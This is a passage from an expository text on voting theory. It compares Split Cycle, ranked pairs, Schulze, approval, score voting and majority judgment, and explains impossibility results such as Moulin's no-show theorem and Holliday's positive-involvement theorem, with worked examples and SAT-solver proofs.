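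Holliday and Pacuit prove the general result for Split Cycle by shortening chains. Every clone has the same margin against any outside option, so if a chain of defeats passes through several clones, we can reroute it through just one of them without weakening any link. Extra clones therefore never give the other options a stronger chain than a single clone would.

Defeats between clones can't help an outsider either. In the 27-voter election from the previous section, minimax elected D because the clones A, B and C lost heavily to one another. D loses under these three rules because it beats nobody, so it belongs to no cycle and its narrow defeats all stand. The clones' defeats by one another only affect which clone wins.

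Ranked pairs needs an extra rule for tied margins. One version tries every order of the tied defeats and elects every option that wins under at least one order. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that this version can violate independence of clones, and *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* notes that finding its winners is NP-complete. Zavist and Tideman's own version is fully independent of clones, but it breaks ties with one designated voter's ballot, which violates anonymity. To restore anonymity, Tideman later suggested running the count once with each voter in that role and electing every option that wins at least once.

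Independence of clones does not determine which clone should win. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study a stricter axiom, which requires a rule to choose among clones as it would if only they were standing. Most common clone-independent rules violate it, but a variant of ranked pairs satisfies it. Suppose D beats D2 by 5 in the example above. D would win if only those two were standing. But D2 beats A, A beats C, and C beats D, all by at least 7. D's win over D2 is therefore the weakest in a cycle, so Split Cycle discards it and D2 ties for the win.

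### When extra support backfires

All three rules satisfy monotonicity and the Pareto property. Like other Condorcet-consistent rules, they violate reinforcement and later-no-harm. The table shows some of the main differences between them, with minimax for comparison.

| | Ranked pairs | Schulze | Split Cycle | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never elects a Condorcet loser | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
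| Independence of clones | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive involvement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity to spoilers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ties become very rare in large electorates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The four-option example shows how ranked pairs violates positive involvement. Suppose the last two voters to arrive both rank B D A C. Before they vote, D beats A by 11, B beats C by 9, C beats D by 9, A beats both B and C by 7, and B beats D by 1. Ranked pairs accepts the three largest defeats, which produce the ranking B C D A, and B wins. After they vote, the margins are those of the original example, and D wins. The two ballots strengthened A's win over C and weakened C's win over D, so ranked pairs now accepts A's win over C and skips C's win over D. Skipping it breaks the chain from B through C and D to A, so A's win over B now counts.

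Schulze can fail in a similar way. Suppose D beats A by 11, A beats C by 9, C beats D by 7, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3 and B beats D by 1. D wins. Its strongest chain to B has strength 5, and B's strongest chain to D has strength 3. If two new voters rank D B A C, those strengths become 3 and 5, and B wins.

Split Cycle avoids this problem. A new ballot that ranks x first reduces the margin of every defeat of x by one vote, and it weakens any link in a chain by at most one vote. A chain that was strong enough to cancel a defeat of x before the new ballot is therefore still strong enough afterwards.

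### The case for Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit argue that x should defeat y only if x beats y head to head. They also argue that incoherent majorities should raise the threshold for a defeat. If x and y belong to the same cycle, x's margin over y must be larger than the smallest margin in each cycle that contains both. In the example, A beats B by 5, but the smallest margin in the four-option cycle is also 5, so A does not defeat B.

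Schulze, by contrast, rules out D because B has a strong chain to it through C. In other elections, Schulze can rule out an option in favour of one that doesn't beat it head to head. Holliday and Pacuit expect the losing side to find such a result hard to accept. Their concern is reasonable, but Split Cycle only postpones the problem, because if B and D tie and the group needs one winner, one of them must still lose. Its supporters may not find a coin toss any easier to accept.

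Their other main argument is that Split Cycle is immune to spoilers, while ranked pairs and Schulze are not. Suppose A beats C by 11, C beats D by 9, B beats D by 7, B beats C by 5, D beats A by 3 and A beats B by 1. Without C, ranked pairs accepts B's win over D and D's win over A, skips A's win over B, and elects B. With C in the race, it accepts the four largest defeats and skips D's win over A, so it can accept A's win over B and elects A. C loses but spoils the election for B, which beats C head to head. Schulze elects B here, but Holliday and Pacuit give an election with five options in which Schulze also has a spoiler.

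Under Split Cycle, B stays undefeated when C joins, because C does not beat B and a new option can only add cycles, which make it harder for the other options to defeat B. But A is undefeated too, so the result is a tie.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proves that any rule satisfying six axioms can recognize only defeats that Split Cycle also recognizes. Five of them are familiar, and the sixth, *Coherent IIA*, weakens Arrow's independence condition. It requires A's defeat of B to survive any change that leaves every voter's ranking of the two the same, unless the change creates or strengthens cycles involving A and B. For example, suppose A beats B by 5 votes in a two-option election, so A defeats B. If C and D then join and create a cycle involving A and B, a rule may withdraw that defeat but may not reverse it.

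That theorem still allows rules that recognize fewer defeats than Split Cycle. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) excludes them with two more axioms. One requires x to defeat y if a majority prefers x to y and no cycle contains both. The other requires that if y does not defeat x, adding a voter who prefers x to y cannot make y defeat x. Split Cycle is the only rule that satisfies all eight axioms. Ranked pairs and Schulze rule out more options than Split Cycle does, so their supporters have to reject at least one of the first six axioms, most naturally Coherent IIA. This is reasonable if they think a chain of large majorities is evidence against an option.

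### One winner or a tie

With few options, Split Cycle seldom produces a tie. In *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, Holliday (2024) counts 1,920 patterns of wins and relative margins for four options when no two margins are equal. Split Cycle leaves two winners in 104 of them. The patterns are not equally likely, and simulations of large electorates averaged only 1.01 winners. Ties are more common with more options. In simulations by Holliday and Pacuit with ten options and 5,001 voters who ranked them at random, Split Cycle produced a tie about 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Schulze.

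A group that needs one winner must break these ties, and its tie-breaker can bring back the problems that Split Cycle avoids. In the spoiler example, a runoff between A and B elects A by one vote, so C is again a spoiler for B. A coin toss can let new voters hurt their own favorite. B was the only undefeated option until the two B D A C voters arrived. Their ballots create the tie with D, so B's chance of winning falls from certainty to one half. Positive involvement guarantees only that B remains among the winners.

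*Stable Voting*, another proposal by Holliday and Pacuit, uses only the ballots to break the tie. It lists every pairing of an undefeated option x with a rival y, in order of x's margin over y, largest first. It elects the first x on the list that would win under the same rule if y were removed. In the spoiler example it elects B, which beats C by 5 and would win if C were removed. A would win if B were removed, but it beats B by only 1, so that pairing comes later on the list.

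Stable Voting violates positive involvement. In the four-option example, it elects B before the last two voters arrive and D afterwards. Finding the winner can also take a long time when there are many options. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) proves that the problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete one. A simpler version considers all the options instead of only the undefeated ones. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* that this version still elects an undefeated option when there are at most six options and no two margins are equal. With the help of a computer search, they found a counterexample with seven options.

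For a group that must decide at once, the advantages of Split Cycle therefore depend on how it breaks ties. Schulze is quick to compute and rarely needs a tie-breaker, which is a good reason to prefer it despite its failures. Split Cycle is more attractive when a tie is acceptable, for example when a committee can discuss the undefeated options and vote again.

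## Approval voting, score voting and median grades

A ranking does not show how much a voter prefers one option to the next, or whether the voter likes any of them. Approval voting, score voting and majority judgment use ballots that contain some of this information. Under *approval voting*, voters mark any number of options, and the option with the most marks wins. To fill in this ballot, a voter needs both a ranking and a cut-off between the options they support and the rest.

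Approval voting can avoid vote splitting by letting voters support several similar candidates at once. *Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) discusses the 1970 election for a US Senate seat in New York. James Buckley, a conservative, won with 39% of the vote against two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger with 37% and Charles Goodell with 24%. The paper cites an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting, with about 59% approval to about 55% for each of the others. Nobody cast approval ballots, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how many candidates people would have approved.

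### One profile, many cut-offs

The winner can change with the approval cut-off even if every voter's ranking stays the same. This table shows the approvals on the 55-voter profile from the first section if every voter approves the same number of options.

| Options each voter approves | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 | A |
| Two | 18 | 26 | 21 | 27 | 18 | D |
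| Three | 18 | 26 | 21 | 45 | 55 | E |

B and C can also win if voters use different cut-offs. For example, B wins with 26 approvals if the 14 voters who rank B second approve their top two and everyone else approves only their favourite. So any of the five options can win, including the Condorcet loser A, even if every voter who approves an option also approves every option they like better.

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, think this fault is serious enough to rule out approval voting as a reform. In their example, 6 voters rank A C B, 5 rank B C A and 4 rank C B A. C is the Condorcet winner and A is the Condorcet loser. If every voter approves their first choice and nobody approves their last, A gets 6 approvals, B gets 5 to 9 and C gets 4 to 15. Any of the three can win, depending on who approves a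 second choice.

Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that the same can happen whenever there are more than two options, under any rule that lets voters turn the same ranking into points in more than one way. This includes the Borda count if voters may leave options unranked. On some profiles, plurality elects the Condorcet winner while approval voting could elect any option.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, reply that this flexibility is an advantage. Two voters with the same ranking may feel differently about their second choice, and each can show this by approving that candidate or not. On this view, the winner should not depend on rankings alone.

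The theorem shows which results are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose each of the 15 voters tosses a coin to decide whether to approve their second choice. C then wins outright about 85% of the time, B about 6% and A about once in 2,700 elections. The rest are ties. Real voters do not choose at random. In their rejoinder, *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988), Saari and Van Newenhizen argue that a large range of profiles has indeterminate results. How much this indeterminacy matters depends on why voters put the cut-off where they do.

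### The axioms that single out approval voting

If we take the approval ballots as given, the case for adding up the approvals is strong. Fishburn proved in 1978 that approval voting is the only rule for such ballots that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and *disjoint equality*. Disjoint equality means that if there are only two voters and they approve no option in common, all the options either of them approves must tie. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* lists Fishburn's theorem alongside similar ones for other rules.

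Later versions replace neutrality with *faithfulness*, which here means that if there is only one voter, the winners are exactly the options that voter approves. Peters (2021), in *Approval Voting*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof of this version. Suppose B has more approvals than C, but a rule elects C. We can add new voters as follows:

- For each voter who approves B but not C, add one who approves only C.
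- For each voter who approves C but not B, add one who approves only B.
- For each voter who approves neither, add one who approves both.

Each original voter and their new partner approve no option in common, so by disjoint equality the pair elects both B and C. A voter who already approves both needs no partner, because by faithfulness that voter alone elects both. By reinforcement, B and C both win when everyone votes together.

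But B had more approvals than C from the original voters, so more of the new voters approve only C than approve only B. The new voters on their own therefore elect only C. If the original voters also elected C, reinforcement would make C the only winner in the combined electorate, which contradicts the previous result. So the rule cannot elect C. A similar argument shows that it must elect every option that ties for the most approvals.

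Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, derive eight characterizations from this theorem, all of which use reinforcement. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) gives another version, which replaces disjoint equality with a form of cancellation requiring all options to tie if they have the same number of approvals. According to Peters's slides, independence of clones can also replace disjoint equality if the rule satisfies anonymity and neutrality. However, this version of independence of clones assumes that everyone who approves an option also approves its clones. A voter who ranks two clones next to each other may still approve only one of them, and if many voters do so, the clones split the vote.

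Disjoint equality is more questionable than it looks. *Axiomatic Analysis of Approval-Based Scoring Rules* (Endriss, 2025), which presents joint work with Tuva Bardal, considers rules in which a ballot approving $k$ options gives each of them $w_k$ points. Suppose one voter approves only A, and another approves B and C. Disjoint equality requires all three to tie, so $w_1 = w_2$. Someone who thinks each voter should have a single vote to divide would prefer $w_k = 1/k$, which gives A one point and B and C half a point each. This alternative also satisfies reinforcement and faithfulness, but approving a second option halves the voter's support for the first.

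These theorems cannot show that approval ballots are better than rankings, since they apply only to approval ballots. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, avoid this limitation by allowing any kind of ballot. Their main axiom, *no single voter overrides*, requires that when one more person votes, at least one of the previous winners still wins. They prove that if a rule also satisfies reinforcement and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, it must turn each ballot into a list of endorsements and elect the candidate with the most endorsements. Plurality and approval voting both do this. Two more axioms leave only approval voting. One requires that a second voter can always cancel out the first voter's ballot, and the other that a voter who can endorse several candidates can also endorse any smaller selection of them.

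The Borda count satisfies all of these axioms except "no single voter overrides". If A leads B by one point among three options, a new voter who ranks B first and A last gives B two points and makes B the only winner. Under approval voting, the same voter could at most create a tie. A supporter of Borda could answer that a close election should be easy to change, and that ranking B two places above A is good evidence for B.

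### When voters see only two classes

Approval voting works best when every voter divides the options into two classes, good and bad, and has no preference within either class. The natural ballot is then to approve all the good options. If $a(x)$ is the number of voters who approve x, those who approve both x and y cancel out, and

$$\text{margin}(x, y) = a(x) - a(y).$$

The approval winner therefore never loses a head-to-head vote, and if it is not tied for first, it is the Condorcet winner. Majority cycles cannot occur, because each margin is the difference between two options' approval totals. The option with the most approvals also has the highest total margin, so Borda elects the same winner and does not conflict with Condorcet here.

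Brams and Fishburn prove that no other rule based on a single round of unranked votes guarantees this result. Suppose 21 voters have two-class preferences: 10 like A and C, 10 like only B, and 1 likes only A. A is the Condorcet winner and wins under approval voting, with 11 approvals to 10 each for B and C. Under plurality, if two of the voters who like both A and C vote for C and the other eight vote for A, B wins with 10 votes to A's 9.

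When voters have two-class preferences, approval voting also gives them no reason to misreport. Vorsatz proves in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* that it is the only anonymous, neutral and strictly monotone rule with this property, and interprets the result as an extension of May's theorem. The result depends heavily on the assumption that preferences have only two classes. Someone choosing between two acceptable job candidates and one hopeless one usually still prefers one of the acceptable candidates, and then has to decide whether to approve both.

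### Deciding where to stop

Under approval voting, approving a favourite never hurts the voter, because it adds a vote for that option and takes none from the others. Voters therefore never have a reason to abandon a favourite, as they sometimes do under plurality. Approving a last choice never helps, so a voter who ranks three options without ties only has to decide whether to approve the second. Approving it can make the favourite lose, so approval voting violates later-no-harm.

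Brams and Fishburn show that with four or more options, a voter may even do best by approving one option and skipping another they like better. Suppose a voter ranks A B C D and knows that every other voter will approve either A and B or C and D. A and B will tie with each other, and so will C and D, but the voter doesn't know which pair will be ahead. Approving A and C breaks both ties in the voter's favor. Approval voting is therefore open to strategy. A theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that the same is true of every reasonable rule for three or more options.

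In a large election, the best strategy is usually simpler. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, assumes that voters know roughly how the options stand and that each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded. A single ballot can change the result only if the top options are almost tied. The leader's most likely rival in such a tie is by far the main challenger, and every other option's is by far the leader. A voter should therefore approve every option they prefer to the leader, and approve the leader only if they prefer it to the main challenger. The strategy gets its name from Laslier (2009), *The Leader rule*.

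Suppose a poll of the 55-voter profile shows D first and E second. If everyone follows the leader rule, E gets 28 approvals, D 27 and B 26, so E takes the lead. When voters apply the rule again to that result, E still gets 28 and D 27, while B falls to 22, so E, the Condorcet winner, stays ahead.

This follows from the leader rule. Every voter approves exactly one of the top two, so more than half the voters approve a leader who stays in front. Every other option's total is the number of voters who prefer it to the leader, which must be less than half, so the leader beats each of them head to head. If there is no Condorcet winner, no leader can stay in front without a tie, because some other option will overtake it.

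Laslier's result makes the indeterminacy less worrying for elections with good polls, since it predicts a particular winner. But it also weakens the reply by Brams and his co-authors. Voters who follow the leader rule need to know only their rankings and the state of the race. They approve any candidate they prefer to the leader, whether slightly or strongly, so their cut-off doesn't show how strongly they feel.

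The prediction also requires voters to agree on who is ahead. In an example Laslier cites from a book by Brams and Fishburn, voters adjust to polls in other ways, and repeated polls cycle through the same results even though there is a Condorcet winner. In a small committee or a survey with no polls beforehand, voters have no leader to respond to, so their cut-offs may better reflect their real opinions.

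### Score voting

In *score voting*, voters directly express how strongly they prefer each option by giving it a score, for example from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Approval voting is score voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. The totals add up across groups of voters, so score voting satisfies reinforcement, and a voter who scores honestly never gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining.

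Score voting can override a majority. Suppose three voters give A 10 and B 8, while two give A 0 and B 10:

| | Three voters, each | Two voters, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 44 |

B wins by 44 to 30, although three of the five voters prefer A. One argument for this result is that each voter in the majority gives up only two points, while each voter in the minority would lose ten if A won. Approval voting gives the same result if the three voters who prefer A approve both options.

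This argument assumes that a point means the same on every ballot, but people have long disagreed about whether we can compare how much different people gain or lose. The two voters who gave A a score of 0 may dislike it intensely, or they may use the whole scale even for small differences.

The best-known axioms for adding up scores come from theorems about ranking options by total *utility*, a number for how good each option is for each person. They therefore support score voting only under the same assumption, that voters' scores measure utility. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* surveys such theorems and reports that d'Aspremont and Gevers derived ranking by total utility from anonymity, the Pareto property, Arrow's independence condition and an axiom about how utilities are measured. The last axiom requires that the result not change if we add a constant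 to all of one person's utilities, or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

An example with two people shows why this leads to comparing total utilities. Suppose x is worth 8 to the first person and 2 to the second, while y is worth 5 to each. Subtracting 5 from all the first person's utilities and 2 from all the second's makes x worth 3 and 0, and y worth 0 and 3. The two options now differ only in which person gets the 3, so they must tie. Their original totals are also equal, at 10 each. If x were worth slightly more to either person, it would win.

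The axiom allows people to have different zero points but requires a common unit, so multiplying only one person's utilities by ten could change the result. Maskin derived the same rule from other axioms, including continuity and a condition that people with no stake in a choice should not affect it. His theorem also requires a common unit.

Voters can exploit this by exaggerating. In the five-voter example, A wins by 30 to 29 if the three voters lower B's score from 8 to 3. Each extra point adds the same amount to an option's total, so a voter in a large election who has a reason to raise an option's score at all usually has a reason to raise it all the way. If everyone votes like this, the ballots contain only 0s and 10s, and score voting becomes approval voting. It offers more than approval voting only when enough people use the middle of the scale honestly.

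### Majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed *majority judgment* as a way to use richer ballots without adding up scores. Voters give each option a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and the option with the highest median grade wins. One reason to prefer grades is that "approve" can mean different things. A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* illustrates Balinski and Laraki's objection with five voters:

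| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| B | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

If voters approve every option that is at least acceptable, A wins 5 to 4. If they approve only options that are at least good, B wins 3 to 2. Majority judgment elects B, because B's median grade is "good" and A's is "acceptable". But its result also depends on which grades the ballot offers. If the only grades were "acceptable" and "not acceptable", majority judgment would elect A, because with two grades it is the same as approval voting.

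Ties between medians are common when there are few grades, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) explains it with an option whose grades are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Starting from the median and moving alternately down and up gives the list 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. If two options have the same median, the rule compares the second entries in their lists, then the third, and so on. With an even number of voters, the median is the lower of the two middle grades.

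The median limits the effect of exaggeration. A voter who has already graded an option above its median cannot raise the median by giving it a still higher grade. In the example where score voting elected B by 44 to 30, majority judgment elects A, with a median of 10 to B's 8, without the majority having to exaggerate. Majority judgment also requires less agreement than score voting about what the grades mean. Voters must mean roughly the same thing by "good", but the step from "poor" to "acceptable" need not be the same size as the step from "acceptable" to "good".

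Majority judgment can still elect a candidate when most voters prefer another. If three voters give A grades of 9, 5 and 1, and give B grades of 10, 4 and 2 respectively, A wins because its median grade is 5 and B's is 4, although the first and third voters prefer B.

Nor does it satisfy reinforcement. Consider two groups of three voters:

| | Grades for A | Grades for B | Medians | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
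| Group one | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 8 | A 3, B 2 | A |
| Group two | 3, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 7 | A 8, B 7 | A |
| Both groups | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 8 | A 3, B 7 | B |

A wins in each group, but B wins by four grades when the groups vote together. A's median falls to 3 in the combined vote because four of the six voters gave it that grade, although only a minority of the second group did. The medians of separate groups do not determine the median of the whole, so officials could not find the winner from the district medians alone.

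*Deepest Voting* (2021) credits Felsenthal and Machover with examples of both this failure and the no-show paradox. To see how easily the paradox arises, suppose three voters grade A 2, 5 and 6, and grade B 4, 4 and 9. A wins with a median of 5 against B's 4. Two more voters then give A 10 and B 9, which raises A's median to 6 and B's to 9, so B wins. By voting, the new voters made their favourite lose even though they gave it the highest possible grade, so majority judgment violates positive involvement as well as participation. They could have avoided this by grading B much lower than they thought it deserved, but the median was supposed to discourage that kind of exaggeration.

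*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) shows that the no-show paradox can occur with as few as four grades, but notes that Balinski and Laraki proved it cannot occur with three. A three-grade ballot therefore avoids this paradox, but it records only one more level of opinion than an approval ballot.

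## Properties that no single rule can combine

Every rule discussed so far violates at least one axiom that looks desirable. A different rule might avoid some of these failures, but others are inevitable because the axioms conflict. An *impossibility theorem* is a proof that no rule satisfies all the axioms in a given set. For example, Condorcet consistency conflicts with later-no-harm, with reinforcement, and, when there are four or more options, with participation.

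### Reinforcement against Condorcet consistency

Suppose a rule is Condorcet-consistent and satisfies reinforcement. Of six voters, two rank the options A B C, two rank them B C A, and two rank them C A B, which creates a majority cycle. The rule must choose at least one option, and the three are symmetric, so we can assume A is among the winners.

In a second group, two voters rank A C B and one ranks C A B. A beats B 3 to 0 and beats C 2 to 1, so A wins there too. Reinforcement therefore requires A to win when all nine vote together. But among the nine, C beats both A and B 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires C to win alone. If the rule had chosen B or C from the cycle, the same argument would work with the options relabelled.

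Young and Levenglick's result led to a proof with 13 voters, and in 2022 the economist Hervé Moulin asked how few voters are needed. Brandt and colleagues found that the answer depends on how much of the axiom the proof uses. The nine-voter proof uses only half of it, which requires an option that wins in both groups to win in the combined vote. With three options, nine is the fewest voters for which that half conflicts with Condorcet consistency. The full axiom also excludes any other winners from the combined vote, and it conflicts with Condorcet consistency once there are eight voters, or five if the rule is anonymous and neutral.

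Five voters are enough to show that no rule can satisfy reinforcement and always elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose two voters rank the options A B C and B A C. If C were among their winners, adding a third voter with the ranking C A B would make C the sole winner by reinforcement, yet A is the Condorcet winner among the three. So C loses, and A and B tie by symmetry. In a separate group of three voters with the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, all three options tie. Reinforcement then requires A and B to tie when all five vote together, but A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 3 to 2.

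Young and Levenglick prove that choosing the Condorcet winner satisfies reinforcement if every profile has one, but that no rule can both choose Condorcet winners and satisfy reinforcement once it must decide even one profile in which every option loses to another. Suppose that A wins such a profile of $n$ voters, although B beats A by $d$ votes. By reinforcement, A must also win two copies of the profile. Now add $n+d$ voters who rank A first and B second, and $n$ who rank B first and A second. A is the Condorcet winner among the new voters, so reinforcement requires A to win the combined vote, but B is the Condorcet winner there.

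Supporters of scoring rules conclude that we should give up Condorcet consistency. In the nine-voter example, the six ballots in the cycle give each option two first places, two second places and two last places. These supporters see the six ballots as a tie, which should not overturn the other three voters' choice of A. Plurality and Borda both elect A. Supporters of Condorcet methods reply that four of the six voters in the cycle prefer C to A. The rule had to choose some option from the cycle, so A's victory there did not show that most of those voters preferred it to C.

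The Condorcet side has the better argument if the two groups are hypothetical, since no actual voters can complain that their district's choice lost. But Brandt and colleagues point out that the proof applies reinforcement in an especially persuasive case. A is already winning and is the Condorcet winner among the new voters, yet adding them makes A lose. Anyone who rejects reinforcement must accept this result too. Kemeny's version of reinforcement applies to complete rankings, so it does not help a group that wants only a winner.

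### Moulin's theorem

Moulin proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988) that with four or more options, no Condorcet-consistent rule that always names a single winner satisfies participation. His proof needed 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters showed in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) that with four options, the two axioms are compatible for up to 11 voters and incompatible for 12 or more.

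Their proof applies participation both to voters who join and to voters who leave. When a voter joins, the winner cannot change to an option that voter likes less. When a voter leaves, the winner cannot change to an option that voter likes more, because the voter would then have done better not to vote. A winning option therefore still wins if a voter who ranks it first joins, or if a voter who ranks it last leaves.

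Start with ten voters, of whom 2 rank A B D C, 2 rank D C A B, 3 rank B D C A and 3 rank C A B D. Swapping A with D and B with C on every ballot produces the same ten ballots, so an argument that excludes A and B as winners also excludes D and C. Suppose, then, that A or B wins. If two A B C D voters join, the winner must still be A or B. Each possibility leads to a contradiction:

| Winner so far | Change in the ballots | Who must win by participation | Condorcet winner |
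|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 12 voters | Two B D C A voters leave, one A C D B voter joins | A | C |
| B, with 12 voters | One D C A B voter and two C A B D voters leave | B or D | None |
| B, with the remaining 9 | Two B A D C voters join | B | A |
| D, with the remaining 9 | One A B C D voter leaves, three D C B A voters join | D | B |

With more than four options, the same proof works if every voter ranks the extra ones last.

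### How a solver finds a readable proof

Brandt, Geist and Peters found this argument with a *SAT solver*, a program that works out whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each possible profile, their conditions use the four statements "A wins", "B wins", "C wins" and "D wins". Exactly one of these must be true, the Condorcet winner must win if there is one, and participation must hold between any two profiles that differ by one voter. Any solution is a voting rule with the desired properties, so if the solver finds that there is no solution, no such rule exists.

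The problem is difficult because there are so many profiles. Four options have 24 possible rankings, so seven voters can produce about 4.6 billion profiles. The researchers therefore began with rules that use only the margins, which leaves far fewer cases. For 15 voters, the list still had 50 million statements and 2 billion conditions, and the solver took 50 minutes.

A solver can find that no rule exists without explaining why. For an explanation, the researchers extracted a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a set of conditions that contradict one another but become compatible if we remove any one of them. When the subset is small, people can read it as a proof whose steps are conditions such as "if A wins here, A still wins after this voter joins".

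The first proof found this way covered only rules based on margins. But it used just ten of the 24 rankings, and the same four ballots appeared in every profile. A second search of profiles of this kind, without the assumption that the rule used only margins, produced a proof that covers every rule.

For up to 11 voters, the solver produced a rule as a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 patterns of margins. The table picks a minimax winner 99.8% of the time but, unlike minimax, never elects a Condorcet loser. A committee of 11 could in theory use it, though the members would have to trust a table that nobody has reduced to a simple procedure. Ordinary rules violate participation with far fewer voters, minimax with as few as seven and Kemeny with as few as four, no matter how they break ties.

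Allowing the rule to declare ties only raises the number of voters at which the problem appears. The rule cannot satisfy participation with 17 or more voters if they judge a tie by its best option, or with 14 or more if they judge it by its worst.

Researchers still use the method. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) relies on a solver for two small cases of its main theorem, including one with two voters, five options and 14,400 profiles. The solver settled both in under a minute. Some results obtained this way lack a readable proof. For the eight-voter conflict between reinforcement and Condorcet consistency, the smallest contradictions that Brandt and colleagues could extract involve hundreds of profiles, unless the rule also satisfies anonymity.

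### Why three options escape

When there are three options, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation. Suppose W is winning when a new voter arrives. If the voter ranks W last, the result cannot get worse for them. If the voter ranks W first, W still wins, for the same reason that minimax satisfies positive involvement.

That leaves a voter with the ranking X W Y, who gets a worse result only if Y wins. But this voter ranks Y last, so Y's worst defeat grows by one vote. W's worst defeat cannot grow by more than one, so Y cannot overtake W.

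With four options, the voter may rank Y third instead of last, and then the last step fails. In the example from the sections on Condorcet methods, minimax elects B, whose worst defeat is to A by 5 votes. D's worst defeat is to C by 7. If two more voters join and rank the options A, B, D, C, B's defeat by A grows to 7. D's defeat by C shrinks to 5, and its defeat by B grows from 3 to 5. D's worst defeat is now by 5, so D wins, even though both new voters prefer B to D.

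The other Condorcet-consistent rules that avoid this problem always choose among the minimax winners. Nanson's rule is one of these rules, but Baldwin's is not. If two voters rank A > C > B, two rank B > A > C and two rank C > B > A, Baldwin's rule produces a three-way tie. Adding a seventh voter who ranks C > A > B makes A the only winner, so C, that voter's favourite, is no longer tied for first.

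### Giving up participation or the Condorcet winner

Some theorists blame Condorcet's principle for these failures. In *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, Woodall (1997) examined nine forms of monotonicity, showed that Condorcet's principle conflicts with many of them, and offered a new rule as a more monotonic alternative. Participation is attractive wherever voting is voluntary because it guarantees that nobody will have reason to regret voting.

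Supporters of Condorcet methods can answer that a no-show paradox can occur under these methods only if at least one of the two elections, with or without the voter's ballot, has no Condorcet winner. Suppose both have one, and the winner is X without the ballot and Y with it. The ballot must have helped Y against X, so the voter prefers Y and has no reason to regret voting. Profiles with no Condorcet winner are very rare in American ranked-choice elections, though common in small online polls.

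Under instant-runoff voting, the no-show paradox can occur even when the same candidate is the Condorcet winner with or without the voters in question. In Alaska in August 2022, Begich was the Condorcet winner whether or not the 5,200 Palin voters turned out, yet they got a worse result by voting than they would have by staying home. The paradox is therefore a stronger argument for preferring Borda or approval voting to Condorcet methods than for preferring instant-runoff voting to them.

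### Holliday's four axioms

Someone who gives up participation may still want positive involvement, which protects only an option that the new voter ranks first. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* proves that with four or more options, if voters may rank options as equal, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes makes an option lose because of a ballot that ranks it first, possibly tied with others. Positive involvement avoids this conflict because its definition covers only ballots that rank the winner alone in first place.

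Wesley Holliday proves in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* that no voting rule can satisfy all four of these axioms: Condorcet consistency, never electing a Condorcet loser, positive involvement and *resolvability*. Resolvability requires that if several options tie, adding a single voter can make any one of them the only winner. Minimax and Split Cycle both satisfy positive involvement, but minimax can elect a Condorcet loser and Split Cycle leaves some ties unresolved.

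The proof relies on the idea of a *defensible* option. Suppose y beats x, and y's supporters want to replace x with y. We can defend x if some option z beats y by at least as much as y beats x, because the same reasoning would then justify replacing y with z. The *defensible set* contains every option that we can defend against all its rivals:

$$D = \{x : \text{for every } y \text{ there is a } z \text{ with } \text{margin}(z,y) \geq \text{margin}(y,x)\}.$$

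In the four-option example, B and D are defensible, but A is not, because D beats A by 13 and no option beats D by more than 7.

The key lemma is that a Condorcet-consistent rule with positive involvement chooses only defensible options. Suppose every voter ranks all the options and the rule chooses an option x that is not defensible. Then some y beats x by $m$ votes, and y's worst defeat is by $k$ votes, where $k < m$. If y had no defeats or ties, it would be the Condorcet winner, and x could not have won. If y has ties but no defeats, $k = 0$. The margins are all odd or all even, so $k$ is at most $m-2$.

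Now add $k+1$ voters who rank x first and y second. By positive involvement, x must still win. But y still beats x, now by $m-k-1 \ge 1$ votes. y's margin over every other option has risen by $k+1$, so it now beats all of them. This makes y the Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect y alone, which contradicts x winning.

The main argument uses five options and begins with 219 voters, of whom 69 rank D A C E B, 64 rank E B A C D, 46 rank B C A E D, 20 rank C D E B A, 18 rank D B A C E and 2 rank E D C B A. Some voters then join or leave:

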